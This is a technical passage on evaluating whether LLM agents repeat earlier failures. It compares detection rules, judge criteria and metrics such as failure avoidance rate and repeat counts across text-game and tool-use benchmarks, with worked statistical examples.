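The rule can also miss a true repeat because the text has changed. If the game prints a move counter with every reply, the reply to GO WEST at step 20 won't match the one recorded at step 13. Many text adventures also describe a room in full on the first visit and more briefly afterwards. A tester can strip out counters before comparing replies, but for shortened descriptions, using the game's internal identifier for the room is safer.

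Matching also misses a repeat of the same failure mode when the wording differs. If the agent types OPEN DOOR twice and the game answers "It's locked" both times, nothing matches the target, so no repeat is recorded, which is wrong if the lesson was to heed refusals.

Anyone reusing the data should also check whether each observation came before or after the action stored with it. The paper's glossary defines a step as an action followed by the observation it returns, but its prompts for Jericho list the observation first and describe the action as a response to it. If the files follow the second order, the observation stored with a mistake is what the agent saw before making it. Finding the same observation in a later run would then show that the agent had reached the same situation, but not that it had repeated the mistake.

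### Strategic errors: matching a stretch of observations

Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves back and forth between a yard and an office. Suppose the recorded loop lasts six steps: yard, office, yard, office, yard, office. The restarted agent visits the yard and the office once each, then four new places. Whether this counts as repeating the loop depends on how the tester calculates recall.

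| Way of counting | Recall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct observations in the target | 2/2 | Recurs |
| Every occurrence, where each step in the window can match only one step in the target | 2/6 | Avoided |
| Every occurrence, where a step in the window can match several steps in the target | 6/6 | Recurs |

The paper does not specify which calculation it uses. If only distinct observations count, visiting the yard alone gives a recall of 1/2, which is enough for a recurrence. An agent that restarts beside the yard could hardly avoid being counted as repeating the failure. The second calculation suits loops best because it depends on how often the agent returned. Even so, an agent that goes from the yard to the office and back just once reaches 3/6, which is also enough for a recurrence.

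The second calculation also favors agents that die early. If the target covers 70 steps and the agent dies after 20, at most 20 of the 70 observations can match. Recall can't exceed 29%, so the calculation counts the failure as avoided whatever the agent did.

Matching observations works worst when the failure is not exploring a direction. In the earlier example, from step 41 to step 110, the agent neglected a northern exit. Suppose those 70 steps contain 20 distinct observations and the tester restarts two agents after step 40.

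The first agent takes the north exit at step 45, finds a key, and returns to use it in the rooms it already knew. It sees 12 of the 20 observations again, a recall of 0.6, so the rule classifies the run as a recurrence. The second agent never takes the north exit and spends its time in a new area to the east. It sees 6 of the 20 again, a recall of 0.3, so the rule classifies the run as an avoidance. Both classifications are wrong because the overlap measures which places the agents visited, not whether they took the exit.

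Shared observations can also mislead when the failure is an inefficient route, because a good route often passes through the same rooms as a bad one. Suppose the recorded agent took 21 steps to complete a route that needs only 10, and saw 14 distinct observations, including all 10 on the short route. An agent that follows the short route sees 10 of those 14 and appears to have repeated the failure.

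### How often the rules are right

Huang and colleagues checked the rules against 132 verdicts on which a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed. The rules matched 81.8% of these verdicts overall, with 88.6% for operational failures and 74.2% for strategic ones. These percentages imply 8 errors in 70 operational cases and 16 in 62 strategic cases.

The paper attributes the lower figure to the greater complexity of strategic failures. A more specific explanation is that a strategic error depends on what the agent did in a series of places, while the rule checks only whether the agent saw those places again. The operational figure is higher than the *Detective* example suggests, perhaps because many environments return more specific messages than "You can't go that way". Both figures may be too high for the benchmark as a whole because they exclude cases where the person and the model disagreed,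 which were probably harder.

The paper does not separate false matches from missed repeats. A false match lowers FAR and a missed repeat raises it, so the published FAR could be wrong in either direction. The errors may also affect some agents more than others. An agent that explores widely will meet more refusals and revisit more of the recorded rooms than one that stays where it is. A memory that encourages exploration could therefore lower FAR without causing any repeated mistakes. This could partly explain why ReMem had both the best score and the lowest FAR on BabyAI, although the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

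### Matching the state and the action

Many of these errors disappear if the detector compares both the agent's actions and the situations in which it took them. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) uses this approach to notice loops while an agent is running. The agent normally uses Jev, a fast model that picks actions from a list without writing out its reasoning. When Jev is about to take an action it has already taken twice in the same state, an LLM takes over for up to two actions.

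The state consists of facts such as the agent's location, what it is carrying, the known condition of objects and the available actions. It leaves out the step number and the history, because these change even when the agent returns to the same situation. Repeating an action in a changed state does not count as a repeated failure, because it can be sensible to try a locked door again after finding the key.

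In one AlfWorld task, which was to put a cool tomato in a microwave, Jev put in a tomato without cooling it. It then examined the closed microwave, opened it, closed it and examined it again. When Jev chose to examine it a third time, the LLM took over, opened the microwave and took out the tomato. Jev then finished the task at step 34. Without help, Jev had not finished by the 100-step limit.

This kind of repetition is a strong sign of failure. In MapReader, a game about navigation and fetching objects, Jev alone solved all 36 tasks in which it never took the same action three times in the same state, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did. Those 64 tasks may also have been harder.

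Preventing the repetition was not enough to solve most of the remaining tasks. When the researchers made Jev choose a different action, repeats beyond the limit fell from 5,462 to about 40, but success rose only from 39% to 62%. With help from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent made 282 such repeats and solved 97% of the tasks.

A test of repeated failures can use the same kind of match with a lower threshold, since one match with the recorded failure is enough. In *Detective*, the failure recurs if the agent types GO WEST in the room without a western exit. The test no longer counts refusals in other rooms, and it now detects a repeat even if the move counter has changed. The tester should treat W, WEST and GO WEST as the same action.

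The main difficulty is deciding which facts belong in the state. Suppose an agent types GO WEST and fails, then picks up a lamp and types GO WEST again in the same room. If the state includes everything the agent is carrying, the lamp makes this a new situation and the detector misses the repeat. If the state leaves out possessions, the detector wrongly counts a repeat when an agent returns to a locked door with the key. The tester should include only facts that could change whether the action is right.

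When an environment doesn't reveal its state, a tester can often use the observation as a partial substitute. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a repeat as the same tool call with identical arguments and the same result, after removing differences in formatting. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers runs the same search three times without marking the server it finds, so it keeps getting the same coordinates. This definition would also flag an agent that sensibly checks twice whether a long job has finished and sees "still running" both times.

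Exact matching can be so strict that it misses repetition. The detector in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts consecutive calls to the same tool whose arguments are identical byte for byte. The count correctly resets when an agent requests the next page of a file, but it would also reset if the agent repeated a command with an extra space. An agent that alternates between two useless calls never gets past a count of one. *CANDID* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer screen, treats clicks on nearby points as the same action and also looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions.

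### Writing a test for each failure

A tester can also write a predicate, a condition that is true or false of a continuation. For the unexplored direction, the predicate is that the agent never went north from that room. It classifies both agents in the earlier example correctly, and checking it requires only the agent's location and actions.

Another option is to run the rule-based detectors that produced BenchTrace's draft labels on the continuations, provided they also check that the failure occurred in the right place. However, each environment needs its own detectors, and BenchTrace has 50 failure modes across its six environments.

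Software developers can turn a bug into a regression test, which checks that the bug has not come back. *Chronicle* (2026) applies this to agents by replaying a recorded incident, running new code at chosen points and supplying recorded responses elsewhere. On six recorded failures, the tests flagged every unfixed version and accepted the fixed versions and harmless edits. Six failures is a small sample. A developer also has to write a test for each incident, so this approach suits a few serious failures better than thousands of test cases.

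Some predicates still depend on judgement. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a loop as a group of steps that repeats the previous group with no observable progress. To apply this definition, the tester needs a similarity threshold or a language model to decide whether the two groups are the same. Where possible, the tester should define progress by something the environment reports, such as a higher score or a milestone.

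A predicate can also be too narrow or too broad. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested written rules and model judges on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support desk, of which 100 were correct and 300 each contained one inserted fault. Eight rules caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms. They missed every fault of the other two types, in which the agent looked up an order again instead of reading the refund policy, or added an invented promise to its reply.

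Mohammadi then wrote another rule requiring the steps to follow a fixed order. It caught all 50 faults in which the agent failed to read the policy and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But when a language model controlled the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the original checks. Some of those runs may have contained real faults, but a rule that accepts only one order of steps will also flag agents that reach the right result in another way. Testers should therefore try a predicate on runs by real agents, including successful ones, before using it to calculate FAR.

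### Model judges with explicit criteria

Some failures are hard to express as a predicate. An agent that trusted an unreliable source, for example, could repeat the mistake with a different source, tool and wording. A language model can judge such cases, but its verdict depends heavily on what the tester asks.

*ProbeAgent* gives its judge an explanation of the original failure and the action that would have corrected it, then asks whether the same error occurred under the specified condition. In the earlier example, where the agent forgot to save its result, a run in which it tries to save but fails would not be a recurrence. Without these details, a judge might count any missing file as one.

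Qi and colleagues give detailed criteria in TRAJDEBUG for deciding whether an agent has switched to a materially different strategy. They wrote them for problems that begin in the environment, such as a web page that returns an error:

1. Clicking back, reloading the page, or retrying the same address, query or tool does not count as a new strategy.
2. If the same problem occurs again later, the earlier switch no longer counts as a fix.
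3. A real switch requires the agent to recognise the problem explicitly and then direct its next action at a different path.

The first two criteria work well for repeated failures. An agent that types LOOK before repeating GO WEST has not changed its strategy, and neither has one that types W instead. An agent looping between the yard and the office changes its strategy if it leaves for the street, but not if it starts the same loop from the other room.

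The third criterion is too strict. An agent that goes north has avoided the mistake whether or not it comments on the missing exit, and some models' full reasoning isn't visible. When calculating FAR, the tester should still require a different path but not explicit recognition.

Qi and colleagues also require two exact quotations for every error, one of the error and one of what it contradicts. If the judge cannot supply both, they discard the error. In *Detective*, the judge would have to quote the refusal and the repeated command. The quotations make verdicts quick to check, but this requirement works less well for omissions because there may be no words to quote.

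Verdicts can be wrong even when the criteria are explicit. TRAJDEBUG found the exact critical step in 34.1% of failed runs on average, and in 24.4% of long coding runs. Recognising a known failure should be easier than finding the cause of an unexplained one, but these results do not measure how much easier.

The tester should also check which verdict the judge's instructions favour in doubtful cases. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a judge that reads a summary of a coding agent's recent actions and decides whether the agent is stuck. Repeating the same kind of edit, test or failure without progress counts as stuck, while changing failures and new hypotheses count as progress. The prompt tells the judge to favour "not stuck" if there is any sign of progress. That makes sense when a wrong "stuck" verdict would interrupt a working agent. In a test of repeated failures, the same instruction would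 make the judge miss repeats and raise FAR.

Mohammadi's results show why a model used to detect faults should also be tested on correct runs. An 8-billion-parameter model caught 99.0% of the inserted faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs. A 14-billion-parameter model caught 85.7% of the faults and flagged none of the correct runs. Taking a majority vote over three answers from the larger model tripled the running time without a measurable gain.

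The larger model also caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 used the same sentence. Both models are small by current standards, so stronger judges may do better, but testing that would require the same comparison with correct runs.

### Choosing a detector

For operational errors, the best default is to match the state and the action. For strategic errors, the tester should write a predicate for each failure mode where the environment provides the facts it needs, and use a model judge for the rest. The conditions for the seven Jericho modes could be as follows.

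| Mode | The failure recurs if |
|---|---|
| Format | An action fails the same format check as the recorded one |
| Feedback blindness | The agent repeats the refused action in the same room and nothing relevant has changed |
| Perception error | The agent is in the right room at some point but never tries the right action |
| Decision error | The agent tries the recorded action on the same object while it is still wrong |
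| Loop | The agent repeats actions in the rooms of the recorded loop without reaching a milestone |
| Route inefficiency | The agent takes more than twice as many steps as the walkthrough between the same two milestones |
| Unexplored direction | The agent has a fair chance to take the exit but never does |

Unlike the other operational modes, perception errors require the detector to look for an action the agent never took. Some continuations also don't clearly show whether the failure happened again. For example, an agent that dies two steps after the restart hasn't taken the northern exit, but it hardly had a chance to. The tester should report such cases separately instead of counting them as avoidances, and should decide beforehand how many steps give the agent a fair chance to act.

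Combining a rule with a judge can reduce the cost, but the result may be wrong unless the tester also checks the cases the rule did not flag. *CANDID* and *TokenEconomizer* use the judge only on cases that a rule has flagged. Suppose 40 of 100 continuations contain the failure, and the rule flags 30 of those and 20 others. The rule alone gives a FAR of 50%, but the correct figure is 60%. A perfect judge would remove the 20 false matches and leave 30, which gives a FAR of 70%. This is still wrong by 10 percentage points, because the judge was not used on the 10 repeats that the rule missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged continuations would reveal the problem.

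The judge's input should omit the framework the agent used, whether the agent received the signal episode, and the rule's verdict, since any of these could influence the judge's verdict in a doubtful case. *CANDID* leaves the rule's evidence out of the judge's prompt for this reason.

Before running any agent, the tester can try the detector on continuations with known answers. The checks on the restored environment already supply two. The detector should flag the one in which the tester makes the recorded mistake, but not the one in which the tester takes the correct action. Two harder continuations are worth adding for *Detective*. In the first, the player types LOOK and then makes the recorded mistake. In the second, the player tries a blocked exit once in a different room. BenchTrace's operational rule would pass the first and fail the second.

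## Counting repeats

The failure avoidance rate (FAR) is the same whether an agent repeats a failed command, such as GO WEST, once or keeps repeating it until the game ends. The failure repeat count (FRC) distinguishes these cases because it is the average number of recurrences per continuation.

### What the count adds

Huang and colleagues reported FRC because GPT-4.1 was the stronger model overall, but its FAR was not much higher than Qwen3-32B's. The table shows both measures on Jericho.

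| Framework | FAR, Qwen3-32B (%) | FAR, GPT-4.1 (%) | FRC, Qwen3-32B | FRC, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 30.1 | 31.3 | 3.31 | 1.74 |
| RAG | 29.0 | 22.2 | 4.41 | 1.80 |
| ReMem | 43.1 | 30.7 | 3.25 | 1.96 |
| MemRL | 31.8 | 29.6 | 4.72 | 1.27 |
| Reflexion | 31.9 | 30.0 | 1.89 | 1.64 |
| EvoTest | 38.1 | 31.7 | 1.91 | 2.32 |
| AutoSkill | 30.8 | 32.2 | 1.99 | 1.32 |

GPT-4.1 repeated the failure less often than Qwen3-32B with every framework except EvoTest. With RAG, it avoided the failure in fewer cases than Qwen3-32B but repeated it less than half as often.

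Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 is better at combining lessons from earlier episodes with lessons from the current one. This can't explain why ReAct's count fell from 3.31 to 1.74 with GPT-4.1, because ReAct keeps nothing from earlier episodes. GPT-4.1 may detect sooner that it is repeating itself, but the count would also be lower if its runs ended earlier or included less time in situations where the mistake was possible.

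Four invented agents, each with ten test cases, show how the two measures can come apart.

| Agent | Repeats of the target failure | FAR | FRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Once in each of seven cases | 30% | 0.7 |
| B | Six times in each of seven cases | 30% | 4.2 |
| C | Once in each of ten cases | 0% | 1.0 |
| D | Ten times in one case | 90% | 1.0 |

A and B avoid the failure equally often, but B keeps repeating it once it has started. C always makes the mistake but then stops, while D nearly always avoids it but has one bad run. The Jericho results include similar pairs. With Qwen3-32B, MemRL and Reflexion have almost the same FAR, but MemRL's count is two and a half times as high. ReAct and ReMem have almost the same count, but their FARs differ by 13 points.

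A few stuck runs can dominate an average. If FRC is averaged over all 471 Jericho cases, one continuation that repeats the failure at each of 98 steps raises it by 0.21. Fourteen such runs would account for the whole gap between MemRL and Reflexion. A tester should therefore publish the distribution of counts as well as the mean.

### A check on the two measures

Suppose there are n test cases and X_i is the number of repeats in case i. FRC is the mean of the X_i, and 1 − FAR is the share of cases in which X_i is at least 1. Each of those cases adds at least 1 to the total number of repeats, so

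FRC = (X_1 + … + X_n) / n ≥ 1 − FAR.

The two sides are equal only if no case has more than one repeat. The inequality holds whenever both measures use the same detection rule and cases.

On AlfWorld, ReAct with Qwen3-32B has a FAR of 15.4%, so its FRC should be at least 0.846, but the reported FRC is 0.65. The figures for the other frameworks fail this check too.

| Framework | Minimum FRC, Qwen3-32B | Reported | Minimum FRC, GPT-4.1 | Reported |
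|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.846 | 0.65 | 0.815 | 0.28 |
| RAG | 0.860 | 0.57 | 0.852 | 0.44 |
| ReMem | 0.726 | 0.63 | 0.708 | 0.41 |
| MemRL | 0.715 | 0.59 | 0.642 | 0.43 |
| Reflexion | 0.839 | 0.59 | 0.835 | 0.46 |
| EvoTest | 0.787 | 0.50 | 0.828 | 0.43 |
| AutoSkill | 0.829 | 0.57 | 0.832 | 0.30 |

All 14 reported counts are too low, and even the smallest gap (0.096) is too large to be a rounding error, so the AlfWorld figures for FAR and FRC cannot come from applying the same rule to the same cases. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the rule or the cases differ, so the two AlfWorld measures should not be combined.

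All 14 Jericho pairs pass, although they could also pass by luck if the two measures followed different rules. If the measures do match, dividing FRC by 1 − FAR gives the average number of repeats in cases with at least one. With Qwen3-32B, ReMem repeated the failure in fewer cases than ReAct, but it averaged 5.7 repeats in those cases, compared with 4.7 for ReAct.

### Repeats per opportunity

Like FAR, FRC depends on the length of the continuation. An agent with a 2% chance of making the mistake at each step will make it an average of 1.96 times in 98 steps and 0.40 times in 20. A tester can correct for this by dividing the number of repeats by the number of opportunities, which are the steps at which the agent could have made the mistake. For the GO WEST failure in *Detective*, an opportunity is any turn the agent spends in the room without a western exit after the game has rejected the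 command.

Suppose one agent spends 40 such turns in the room and repeats the command four times, while another spends five and repeats it twice. The second agent has the lower count, but it repeated the command on 40% of those turns, compared with 10% for the first.

The tester also has to decide how to combine cases. If an agent repeats the failure at 1 of 2 opportunities in one case and at 2 of 40 in another, the pooled rate is 3/42, or 7%, while the average of the two rates is 27.5%. Pooling gives more weight to cases with many opportunities. A case with no opportunities has no rate, so the tester should report it separately.

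Rates per opportunity can still be unfair because agents create many of their own opportunities. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models on 169 phone-app tasks and measured how often each returned to a valid route after leaving it. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol returned after 56.5% of its departures, the lowest rate of any model, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B after 78.9%. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed 63.9% of the tasks and UI-TARS only 10.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol left the route much less often, and its departures may have been harder to undo.

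A restart test can give every agent the same first opportunity to repeat a failure by starting them all from a point just before it. The repeat rate at that opportunity is therefore the fairest to compare across agents, and the tester can report it separately from the rate at later opportunities.

### Agents that die or stall early

An agent that dies or stalls soon after the restart tends to have a low FRC as well as a high FAR.

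Medical researchers have a similar problem when they count hospital admissions, because patients who die can't be admitted again. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* describes one solution, the "while-alive" rate, which divides the number of events by time alive. In the example with a 2% chance at each step, this rate is 2% whether the agent survives for 20 steps or 98.

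However, *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* (2026) warns that a test based on this rate is fair only if the underlying event rate is constant over time. Suppose a game has 50 easy steps, each with a 1% chance of a repeat, followed by 50 harder steps, each with a 5% chance. An agent that dies at step 50 has an expected rate of 1%, while one that survives to step 100 has an expected rate of 3%, even though they behave identically up to step 50. Comparing agents only over the same part of the game avoids this bias.

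A rate also doesn't count dying as a bad outcome. *The estimands framework*, a primer on defining outcomes in clinical trials, gives the example of covid-19 patients who spend fewer days on a ventilator because they die. Researchers can count days alive without a ventilator instead. The equivalent for agents is the share of cases in which the agent neither repeats the failure nor dies. If FAR is 70% but the agent dies in 30 of every 100 cases without repeating the failure, this share is 40%. The tester should distinguish these deaths from runs that end early because the agent finished the task.

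### Time to the first repeat

Two agents with the same FAR and FRC can differ in when they first repeat a failure. An agent that types GO WEST immediately after the restart probably never applied the lesson. One that avoids the command for 80 steps and then uses it may have lost track of the lesson.

Deaths complicate this measure too. Suppose that in 100 continuations, 50 agents die at step 10 without a repeat, and 25 of the other 50 first repeat the failure at step 20. By step 20, 25% of the agents have repeated it. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a common method, would give 50% if the tester treated the dead agents as lost from view, because it would assume that they went on to repeat the failure at the same rate as the survivors. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* warns against this overestimate and recommends also reporting the competing event, which here is death. The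 tester would then report that 25% repeated the failure and 50% died first.

### One loop or many repeats

A bout is a stretch of repeats that belong together. An agent that types GO WEST at every step from 13 to 32 makes the mistake 20 times but gets stuck only once, so it has one bout. Another agent might also make 20 repeats, but in five bouts of four, stopping in between. Counting bouts as well as individual repeats distinguishes the two agents.

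The number of bouts depends on the rule for ending a bout. Suppose an agent alternates GO WEST and LOOK until it has typed GO WEST ten times. This counts as ten bouts if any other action ends a bout, but as one if a bout ends only when the agent leaves the room. The second rule is usually better for this failure, since LOOK doesn't change the situation.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, uses a coarser unit. It counts each unmet goal or broken safety rule at most once per episode. It then reports two percentages from other runs by the same model on the same task: how often the model performed a step it had omitted, and how often it failed the same item again. A step linked to two failed items counts twice in the first percentage, so the two need not add up to 100%, and the repeat rate can't be found by subtracting the first from 100%.

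### Overlapping windows

Strategic errors create another kind of double counting. BenchTrace's sliding-window rule gives a yes/no result, but counting every matching window would greatly overstate the number of repeats.

Suppose the target is a six-step loop between the yard and the office, and the agent makes the same loop once, at steps 20 to 25, visiting other places before and after. The window starting at step 20 matches all six observations. The windows starting at steps 17 and 23 each match three, which is enough because the threshold is half of the target, and the five windows between them match more. One loop therefore produces seven matches. The BenchTrace paper does not specify how FRC handles these overlaps.

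Merging the seven windows gives the right number of loops, but the merged stretch runs from step 17 to step 28, twice as long as the real loop. A better method is to keep the window with the best match, discard every window that overlaps it, and repeat with the remaining windows.

Another option is to count the steps an agent spends in loops. Zhang and colleagues define a loop burden rate, the share of steps covered by at least one loop. They calculate it only for runs that contain a loop, so it needs to be reported with the share of runs that do. With detailed instructions, 65% of failed runs and 21% of successful ones contained a loop. In the runs with loops, loops took up 64% of the steps in failed runs and 43% in successful ones.

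The burden rate is misleading by itself because it doesn't measure how many runs contain loops. If all runs are equally long, an agent that loops in 10% of its runs and spends 60% of those runs looping wastes 6% of its steps. An agent that loops in 80% of its runs and spends 30% of those runs looping has a lower burden rate, but it wastes 24% of its steps.

### MemArbiter's four measures

*MemArbiter* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition within a single run. Its system selects which parts of the run so far appear in the agent's prompt. The paper compares this system with two simpler methods on 134 AlfWorld tasks. One method searches the history for relevant lines, and the other keeps the most recent records. The table gives the results, in percent, for Qwen3.6-27B with memory limited to 500 tokens.

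| Measure | What it counts | MemArbiter | Search | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed-action repetition | Failed actions that the agent repeats at the next step | 26.7 | 47.1 | 80.8 |
| One-step recovery | Failed actions followed by one that the environment accepts | 59.9 | 41.7 | 18.5 |
| Adjacent repetition | Identical consecutive actions, whether or not they fail | 4.2 | 15.7 | 29.9 |
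| State-action recurrence | Actions already taken after the same observation in that run | 13.0 | 27.0 | 38.5 |
| Task success | Tasks completed within 50 steps | 82.8 | 61.9 | 50.7 |

The first two measures use only the 29 tasks in which all three methods had at least one failed action. Dong and colleagues calculate a rate for each task and then average the rates, so a task with a long loop has no more weight than any other. Using only these 29 tasks makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out every task in which at least one method had no failed actions.

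Failed-action repetition still depends on the length of a loop, because each failed repeat is also a new failure. An agent that types GO WEST twice and then leaves has two failures, one of which it repeated, so its rate is 50%. If it types the command ten times before leaving, the rate is 90%.

Failed-action repetition also misses an agent that types LOOK between two attempts to go west. State-action recurrence can catch this, because both attempts follow the same room description. But if the observation is only the game's latest reply, state-action recurrence misses the repeated GO WEST at step 13 of the original example, because that command follows a refusal and the one at step 12 follows a room description. A tester who uses both measures will catch both patterns.

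Repeating a failed action is sometimes sensible, such as when a web service is briefly unavailable. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, allows for this with a measure called Loop Escape, which penalises a repeated action only if it fails again. If an agent immediately repeats 20 of 100 failed calls and five of the repeats succeed, its Loop Escape score is 85%. A measure that penalised every repeat would give 80%.

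### Error Recurrence Rate

Liang and colleagues use a measure that lies between a yes/no verdict and a count. For a family of N tasks, each with one episode, the Error Recurrence Rate (ERR) is

ERR = (1/N) × Σ min(1, E_i / max(1, K_i)).

E_i is the number of times the agent repeats a known error in episode i, and K_i is the number of decisions in that episode that depend on memory. If an episode has four such decisions and the agent repeats one error once, the episode contributes 0.25. The formula does not depend on which decisions the errors occur in, so if the agent gets one decision wrong four times and the other three right, the episode contributes 1.

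In the released benchmark, every episode has exactly one such decision, so ERR is the share of episodes with at least one repeated error. An agent that tries the locked drawer twice has E_i = 2 but contributes 1, the same as an agent that tries it once. In this form, ERR is like 1 − FAR and does not measure how often an agent repeats an error within an episode.

An agent that achieves little can also have the same ERR as one that often succeeds. On tasks that require an agent to generalise from earlier corrections, Qwen3-VL-32B and RoboBrain2.5-8B-NV both had an ERR of 18.2%, but Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded in 63.1% of those episodes and RoboBrain2.5-8B-NV in none.

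### Reporting the outcome as well

Reducing repeats does not necessarily improve an agent's results. Gumaan tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 24 tool-use tasks with up to six steps each. Under the standard setup, 31% of its failed actions were exact copies of an earlier failed action, and 29% of runs ended in a loop. Preventing the model from generating a call that had already failed cut these figures to 8% and 12%, but the model made new mistakes instead, and success stayed at 42%.

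With an instruction not to repeat failed calls, success rose to 58%, but exact repeats fell only to 24%, a drop small enough to be chance. The instruction did better than the ban on success but worse on repeats, so a tester who used only one of these measures would choose between them based on which one it was.

The invented results below, for two agents with 100 continuations each, show how much the choice of measure can matter.

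| Measure | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | 60% | 60% |
| FRC | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Bouts per case | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Opportunities per case | 10 | 1.6 |
| Repeats per opportunity | 40% | 50% |
| Died early | 5% | 50% |
| Completed the task | 30% | 10% |

Q looks five times better than P by FRC, but it dies in half of its cases and is slightly more likely than P to make the mistake when it has the chance. P's high count comes from 40 bouts of ten repeats each, so P most needs a way to stop repeating the mistake once it has started.

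To calculate all these measures, the tester needs to record five things for each continuation: the step of every repeat, where each bout begins and ends, the number of opportunities, the number of steps, and how the run ended. If FAR and FRC both come from this record, an FRC below 1 − FAR means there is a mistake in the calculation.

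## Testing for the same error in new tasks

A restart shows whether an agent fails again in one recorded situation. If the agent in *Detective* repeats GO WEST after the refusal, it may ignore refusals in general, or something about that room and the steps before it may have led to the mistake. A tester can find out which by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change everything else.

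*ProbeAgent* describes a system that automates this. Its developers applied it to 22 agent configurations, which combined 15 models with seven harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). They generated 347 environments from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks and collected 1,244 failures.

### From one failure to several new tasks

When an agent fails a task, a language model reads the trajectory and the checker's feedback, then writes a four-part explanation of the error. For the agent that analysed a CSV file and forgot to save the result, it would look like this:

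| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing action | The agent did not save its result |
| Point in the task | After the calculation |
| Trigger | The task requires a file |
| Correction | Write the file before stopping |

A builder model then writes new tasks, called siblings, that contain the same trigger. It can change the subject, data, tools, names and output format. The system schedules three siblings for each new kind of failure.

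A sibling has to pass three checks before the agent sees it. First, the reference solution must succeed and doing nothing must fail. Second, the checker's source code must be open to inspection. Third, the builder's model, in a separate session with read-only access, compares the instructions with the environment and looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers. The builder can revise a rejected task but must finish within five rounds or 30 minutes.

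Over 1,451 rounds of building, which included other tasks as well as siblings, running the reference solution and the empty attempt eliminated 349 candidates. The model reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. Its most common finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work. A manual audit of 20 environments still found one with a wrong expected answer and five more with an ambiguous output format.

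These checks establish that a task is sound, but the paper describes no separate check that the rewritten task keeps the trigger. *CoArena* (2026) includes a similar check. It turns a failed run into a test environment, replays the run there, and rejects the environment if the failure doesn't recur. A sibling has different files and tools, so the original run won't replay in it. The tester could instead write a short run that makes the mistake and confirm that the sibling allows it.

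To show that the trigger causes the error, the tester also needs a matching task without the trigger, because every sibling contains it. *HERA* (2026), which studies when agents should decline a task, builds its tasks in pairs, one feasible and one infeasible. A tester could also use a pair for the agent that built a website in the wrong directory after a command failed silently. The command would fail silently in one version and print an error in the other. If the agent made the mistake equally often in both, the silent failure would not be the trigger.

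### The verdicts and what people checked

The agent attempts each sibling task three times. A model judge checks each run for the original error, and the sibling counts as reproducing the error if the judge finds it in any run. The verdict depends on how many siblings reproduce the error.

| Verdict | Siblings tested | Siblings that reproduce the error | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behavior | At least 3 | At least two-thirds | 20 |
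| Weak | At least 3 | Some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Task-specific | At least 3 | None | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than 3 | Any number | 25 |

These 119 explanations come from a set of 239. The other 120 did not reach sibling testing within the search budget, and only 94 of the 239 received a verdict other than "unverified".

Calling an error "task-specific" because it didn't recur in a sibling task claims more than the evidence supports. The error may have depended on the original task, but it may also be rare, or the explanation for it may be wrong. The agent may also fail earlier in the sibling task for some other reason. For example, if it never finishes the calculation, it can't repeat the error of not saving the result, so the judge records no recurrence. Rerunning a whole task has the same weakness.

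The human checks covered a different part of the system, its descriptions of failure groups. *ProbeAgent* sorts similar failures into 565 groups, and it produced a description for 536 of them. Two annotators each read 30 failures, with each failure paired once with its assigned description and once with a similar description from another group. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. This is decent evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but it doesn't show that the errors recur. Only 161 of the 565 groups are linked to a sibling test, and 33 of them received the verdict "agent behavior".

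The paper reports no human check of the recurrence judge, though *Memphis* (2026) gives some reason to want one. *Memphis* turns a model's real-world attempt at a job involving lights, stands and wiring into a simulated task, and counts how often agents fail in the same ways. Two model raters, working without the trial names, agreed on 107 of 120 labels (a kappa of 0.78). Their agreement with the researchers' own labels was lower (0.65 and 0.50), and both marked more failures than the researchers did, so agreement between models doesn't rule out a shared tendency to overcount repeats.

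### What the any-run rule implies

Suppose an agent makes an error in 30% of its runs. The chance that it makes the error at least once in three runs of a sibling is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

The verdict "agent behavior" requires at least two of three siblings to count, which has probability

3 × 0.657² × 0.343 + 0.657³ ≈ 0.73.

An error that the agent makes in only 30% of its runs would therefore usually get this verdict. At an error rate of about 21%, the chance of this verdict is 50%. The table gives the chance of each verdict at other error rates, with three siblings and three runs of each.

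| Error rate per run | A sibling counts | Agent behavior | Weak | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 20% | 49% | 48% | 38% | 13% |
| 30% | 66% | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 88% | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |

The verdict also depends on how many times the tester runs each sibling. With six runs instead of three, the same agent, with an error rate of 30%, would get the verdict "agent behavior" 96% of the time. Extra runs also give the judge more chances to report an error that isn't there.

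The rule is still useful, because an error that turns up in 30% of runs across unrelated tasks is worth fixing. But "agent behavior" should mean that the error occurs in more than one task, and a reader could easily think it means that the agent usually makes the error.

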